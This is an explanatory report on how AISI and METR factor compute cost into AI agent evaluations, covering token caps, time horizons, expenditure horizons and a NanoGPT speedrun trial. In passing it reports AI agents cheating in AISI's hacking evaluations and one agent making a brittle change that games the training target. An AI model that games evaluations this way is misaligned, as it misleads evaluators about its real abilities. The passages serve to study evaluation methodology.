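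AISI still compares models using the 2.5-million-token cap, though it acknowledges that the cap understates what they can do. Keeping the same limit makes new results comparable with old ones, and models fail often enough under it for AISI to measure a horizon. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used the cap to find which older closed models performed about as well as two open-weight models. The matches were the same at 50 million tokens, so a small budget can be enough for comparing models even when it is too small to show their full abilities.

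That comparison also gives an example of falling prices. On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later with published weights, cost $0.28 at the developer's advertised price.

### Whether an attacker would know the answer was right

A high score at a large budget may depend on feedback that a real user would not have. In AISI's hacking tests, the agent learned whether it had completed the task. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much such feedback matters on their other benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, but 8.3 when it did not. Feedback helped less on SWE-Bench Pro, and it had no statistically significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

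McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof. Hacking is often similar, since an attacker can usually tell whether they have gained access to a system. But nothing would immediately confirm that advice on a biological weapon was right, and finding out could take weeks of laboratory work. The results without feedback are the better guide to that kind of danger.

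Even those results are generous in one respect, because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. A user with 12 different answers and no way to test them would have to guess. In a small pilot, however, a language model that chose among the answers made up much of the drop in scores on some benchmarks.

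Real targets may also have people defending them. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an agent can keep trying until it runs out of tokens. If defenders had an independent 0.5% chance of noticing the agent on each turn, an agent that took 1,000 turns would escape notice less than 1% of the time. Detection matters less for work that attackers can do on their own computers, such as studying a copy of a program, where a larger budget adds no risk of being noticed.

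Some of the successes may not be genuine, either. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report performance across the full range of budgets, along with the rules on feedback, resubmission and separate attempts. Someone worried about well-funded attackers can check whether performance was still rising at the largest budget tested. A score at 50 million tokens may overstate what people with little money can do at today's prices.

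## How METR compares the cost of AI agents with human labor

Ten dollars is very little to pay for an AI agent's attempt at a task that would take an engineer two days, but too much for one that would take a minute. METR compares agents with human labor in two ways. Its time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Its newer expenditure horizon compares what an agent and a person can each achieve with the same amount of money.

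### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks as quickly as they can, and records their times. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four hours, the task counts as two hours long. METR estimates the length of tasks for which it has no reliable times.

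METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its staff then test the agent. They first choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks. Next, they run the agent six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in total, with limits on tokens and time. Afterwards they check whether the agent cheated and whether the model had enough tokens.

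The last step is to fit a curve to the results. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the method, use this formula:

chance of success = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the length of the task, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The fit finds the values of *h* and *β* that best match the agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the agent's chance of success is 50%, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. The value of *β* determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, the same curve gives it a 20% chance of success on a ten-hour task.

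This calculation does not include cost. An agent with a two-hour horizon may have spent $1 or $1,000 on a two-hour task. When the philosopher Toby Ord asked METR for its cost data, METR said it wants its headline figures to show the best performance a model can reach, whatever the cost. Ord reports in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that METR runs agents until their performance has levelled off, and sometimes far beyond that point. The extra spending does not distort the horizon, but METR's total bill therefore does not show how much the agent needed to reach that horizon.

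This approach works only if the agent reaches a plateau before the test ends. According to Ord, METR published a chart of GPT-5's performance against cost partly to show that the test might have ended too early.

### What runs cost compared with salaries

In an early comparison of agents' costs with human salaries, Kwa and colleagues assumed that a human expert earns $143.61 an hour, the average salary of an engineer at one of Google's middle grades divided by 2,000 hours. More than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what the expert would have earned. For a two-hour task, such a run would cost less than $29, while the expert would earn $287.

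Most of the models' performance also levelled off well before they reached their token limits. Kwa and colleagues concluded that agents could use much more computation and still compete with experts on price, if the extra computation improved their performance. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and the price comparison leaves out failed runs.

METR researcher David Rein described a similar situation in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a late September 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast. METR was limiting agents to about 8 million tokens and telling them the limit. Rein thought this made an agent at least ten times cheaper than a suitable expert on the longer tasks. He did not have exact figures, partly because providers charge less for text that a model has already processed.

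Cost was therefore not one of METR's main concerns at the time. Rein expected very long tasks to become expensive as models learned to make better use of computation. Evaluators would then need to measure how the success rate changes with cost.

A limit that holds an agent to a tenth of the cost of human labor is also quite low. METR's 2024 guidelines for dangerous-capability tests had suggested a limit of at least twice the cost of human labor, which is 20 times as high. The lower limit is reasonable for agents whose performance stops improving before they reach it. But AISI later found that agents needed more than 10 million tokens to solve some of its hacking tasks, and they would have failed those tasks under the limit Rein described.

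### Human pay as a budget

In 2026, Joel Becker and a co-author argued in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor* that many benchmarks stop agents too early. They proposed letting an agent spend until its performance levels off or, if the evaluator cares about cost, until it has cost more than a person would.

Their clearest example is WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems. The benchmark's creator estimates that each problem would take a person a few hours, which amounts to hundreds of dollars of labor, but agents spend at most a few dollars per run. Becker and his co-author think that recent models would do much better with a comparable budget and might solve nearly every problem. They have not tested this prediction. At $300 per run, testing one model five times on each of the 19 problems would cost $28,500.

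METR's staff expected scores on their research-engineering tasks to level off as they allowed more attempts and kept the best result, but scores kept rising. Scores within a single long attempt usually did level off. Taking the best of many attempts works well on these tasks because the agent can see its score and use it to choose which solution to keep.

A higher limit doesn't help if the agent stops early. PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours to improve a small language model. Becker and his co-author note that several models stopped after two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tended to score higher. An evaluator may therefore have to prompt the agent to continue as well as pay for more tokens.

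Human pay is a natural reference point because many users could hire a person instead. If an agent costs more than a person who would do equally good work, those users have little reason to choose the agent unless speed or secrecy matters. A budget tied to pay also grows with the time a person would need for the task. At $150 an hour, the budget would be $25 for a ten-minute task and $1,500 for a ten-hour one, whereas a fixed token cap gives both the same allowance.

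However, an attacker might spend more on an agent than the same human labor would normally cost. Suppose that planning an attack takes an expert eight hours, which would cost $1,200 at $150 an hour. If every qualified expert would refuse or call the police, the attacker cannot buy the work at that price. An agent that can do it for $10,000 is then the cheapest option, and the attacker may well pay if the attack is worth more than that to them. A safety evaluator who stops spending on compute at $1,200 would miss the capability.

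### Do agents cost more per hour on harder tasks?

Ord objects that a trend in time horizons can mislead people about what will be practical. If agents can do longer tasks only because they use more and more computation, each new capability may at first be too expensive to use. He calculates an agent's hourly cost by dividing the cost at which it reaches a given horizon by the length of that horizon in human hours. He compares this with the cost of a human software engineer, which he puts at $120 an hour.

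Ord took his figures from METR's chart for GPT-5, which plots the 50% time horizon against spending. The last two columns below are his hourly figures multiplied by the length of the task.

| Model and task length | Agent's cost per human hour | Agent's cost per task | Human's cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 45 minutes | $13 | about $10 | $90 |
| GPT-5, 2 hours | $120 | $240 | $240 |
| o3, 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 | $180 |

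GPT-5 costs about 25 times as much to run on a task that is nearly three times as long. On two-hour tasks, the agent costs the same as a person but fails half the time.

Ord warns against relying too heavily on the comparison with human pay, because METR appears to have estimated its prices for the OpenAI models from the older model o1. The true costs could be several times lower. A wrong price per token would not explain why GPT-5's hourly cost rises ninefold between the two task lengths, since it would change both figures by the same factor.

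AISI's power law, in which the tokens an agent needs grow as *T*ᵃ with the human time *T*, seems to point the other way. If every token costs the same and human pay is proportional to time, then:

agent's cost ÷ human's cost ∝ *T*ᵃ ÷ *T* = *T*ᵃ⁻¹

If *a* is 1, the top of AISI's range, an agent costs the same fraction of human pay on tasks of any length. If *a* is 0.7, the bottom of the range, that fraction is about half as large for ten-hour tasks as for one-hour tasks, because 10⁻⁰·³ is about 0.5. On this evidence, agents don't become more expensive relative to people as tasks get longer, and may become cheaper.

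The two findings can both be true because they concern different attempts. AISI based its relation on the cheapest success at each task and left out failures. Ord looked at the budget a particular model needs to reach a 50% success rate near the limit of its ability.

Suppose ten tasks would each take a person two hours and cost $240 in pay. An agent solves five of them, at costs of $2, $4, $10, $40 and $240, and spends its $240 limit on each of the five it fails. The median success costs $10, or $5 per human hour. Ord's method gives $120 per human hour, because the agent solves half of the tasks only if it may spend $240 on each. The total bill, including failures, is $1,496, or about $299 per solved task. Most of the successes cost far less than a person's pay, but someone who needed all ten tasks done might still prefer to hire a person.

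Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes a related point against Ord. An agent's bill can rise because it is doing more work or because it costs a larger share of what a person would charge for the same work. Only the second brings the agent closer to costing more than a person. Redwood suspects that most of the progress in 2025 came without a rise in relative cost, but its graphs illustrate the distinction with invented data, so they aren't evidence for this.

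Even if Ord is right, the high prices may not last. If o3's price fell at the rates Gundlach and colleagues estimated for benchmarks, it would drop from $350 to the human price of $120 in about six to eight months. Ord's objection therefore weakens the headline trend more as a forecast of when businesses will adopt agents than as an early warning.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that includes cost from the start. It identified two weaknesses in the time horizon. Pass-or-fail scoring treats a solution that almost reaches the target the same as no progress, and the method does not fully specify how much agents or people may spend on tokens, experiments or other resources. METR thinks the second weakness matters little if agents stop improving at a cost far below that of human labor, but becomes important if they are still improving after spending as much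 as a person would cost.

The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI agent and people achieve the same score on a problem. The problem must have a continuous score, such as how fast a program runs. The evaluator estimates how the score improves with spending, first for the agent and then for people. Both estimates should include the cost of experiments. METR expects the agent's score to rise faster at first and then flatten, so that the agent achieves more on budgets below the horizon and people achieve more on budgets above it.

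An agent that beats a person with $1,000 may not double its lead by running again. METR compares improvements to apples on a tree. If the agent can reach only the low branches, few apples are left for a second run, while a person can keep picking from higher up.

### The NanoGPT trial

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight specialised chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

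To estimate the human curve, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their improvements. They recalled spending 142 hours on changes that together gained 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind other contributions from their code and discussions, and scaled up the model's estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. METR settled on about 16 hours per 1% gain. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

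METR then gave six models one run each, starting from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds of training. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days on tokens and experiments. Because training times vary by chance, METR timed every apparent improvement at least 40 times. Two of the older models, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1, turned out to have made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

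These gains are small. At METR's rate of $2,500 in human labor per 1% improvement, a horizon of $3,000 means that the agent and a person would each achieve about 1.2% with that money. Opus 4.8, which had the longest horizon, improved the training time by about 1.5% in total. $10,000 of human labor would have bought 4%.

Some of the improvements were also too fragile to be useful. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain came from changes worth accepting, which would reduce the gain to about 0.9%. For example, he rejected as too brittle a change that kept training until the model first reached the target.

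### How far to trust the trial

The agents spent their money inefficiently. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR attributes this to its own setup, which gave the agents 32 chips to use throughout. Cheaper experiments would have moved the agents' curves to the left, but the effect on the horizon would have been limited unless the agents also found new improvements. With a total gain of 1.5%, Opus 4.8 could not have had a horizon above $3,750 even if its experiments had been free.

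The human cost estimate is a larger source of uncertainty. Contributors may not remember how long they spent on failed ideas, and the estimate leaves out other people's research that inspired some of the changes. METR recalculated the horizons with lower and higher human costs. The table also shows the gain at which the two curves cross, which is the horizon divided by the assumed human cost of a 1% gain.

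| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

METR argues the gain should be less sensitive to this assumption than the horizon. This is true for the two higher estimates, between which the horizons grow about fourfold and the gains barely change. But at the lowest estimate, both the horizons and the gains almost disappear, and GPT-5.5 moves ahead of Opus 4.8. If human contributors are much more efficient than METR assumed, the agents were better value only for the first $100 or so.

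People outside the companies also don't know whether the models had trained on this problem. In earlier runs that started from a 2024 record, Opus 4.7 openly used improvements it remembered from later in the contest. None of the models showed knowledge of later records when they started from the newer one, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they use the contest in training. METR says in one place that such training would make the horizon too short and in another that it would overstate the agent's returns. The second seems more likely, since a model that has trained on a problem should do better on it. However, the starting record already included at least one improvement made by AI, which may have left fewer easy gains for the agents.

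The trial tested only agents working alone. A person who uses an agent for some of the work might do better than a person or an agent alone, but METR has not measured this.

### When the curves do not cross

The expenditure horizon also stops working if agents become better than people at every budget. Three days after proposing it, METR published a review of alternative measures that addresses this case. One option is to choose a fixed score and compare the costs of reaching it:

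human-relative cost = (human's cost to reach the score) ÷ (agent's cost to reach the score)

If a 1% improvement costs $2,500 with human labor and $500 with an agent, the ratio of human cost to agent cost is 5. This ratio is meaningful even when the agent is always cheaper, but only if the agent can reach the chosen score.

The METR review also covers the score at the plateau, the measure closest to what safety evaluators usually want. If the curve never flattens, the review suggests reporting how quickly the score rises with spending, for example the gain for each doubling of the budget. It generally does not recommend one measure over another.
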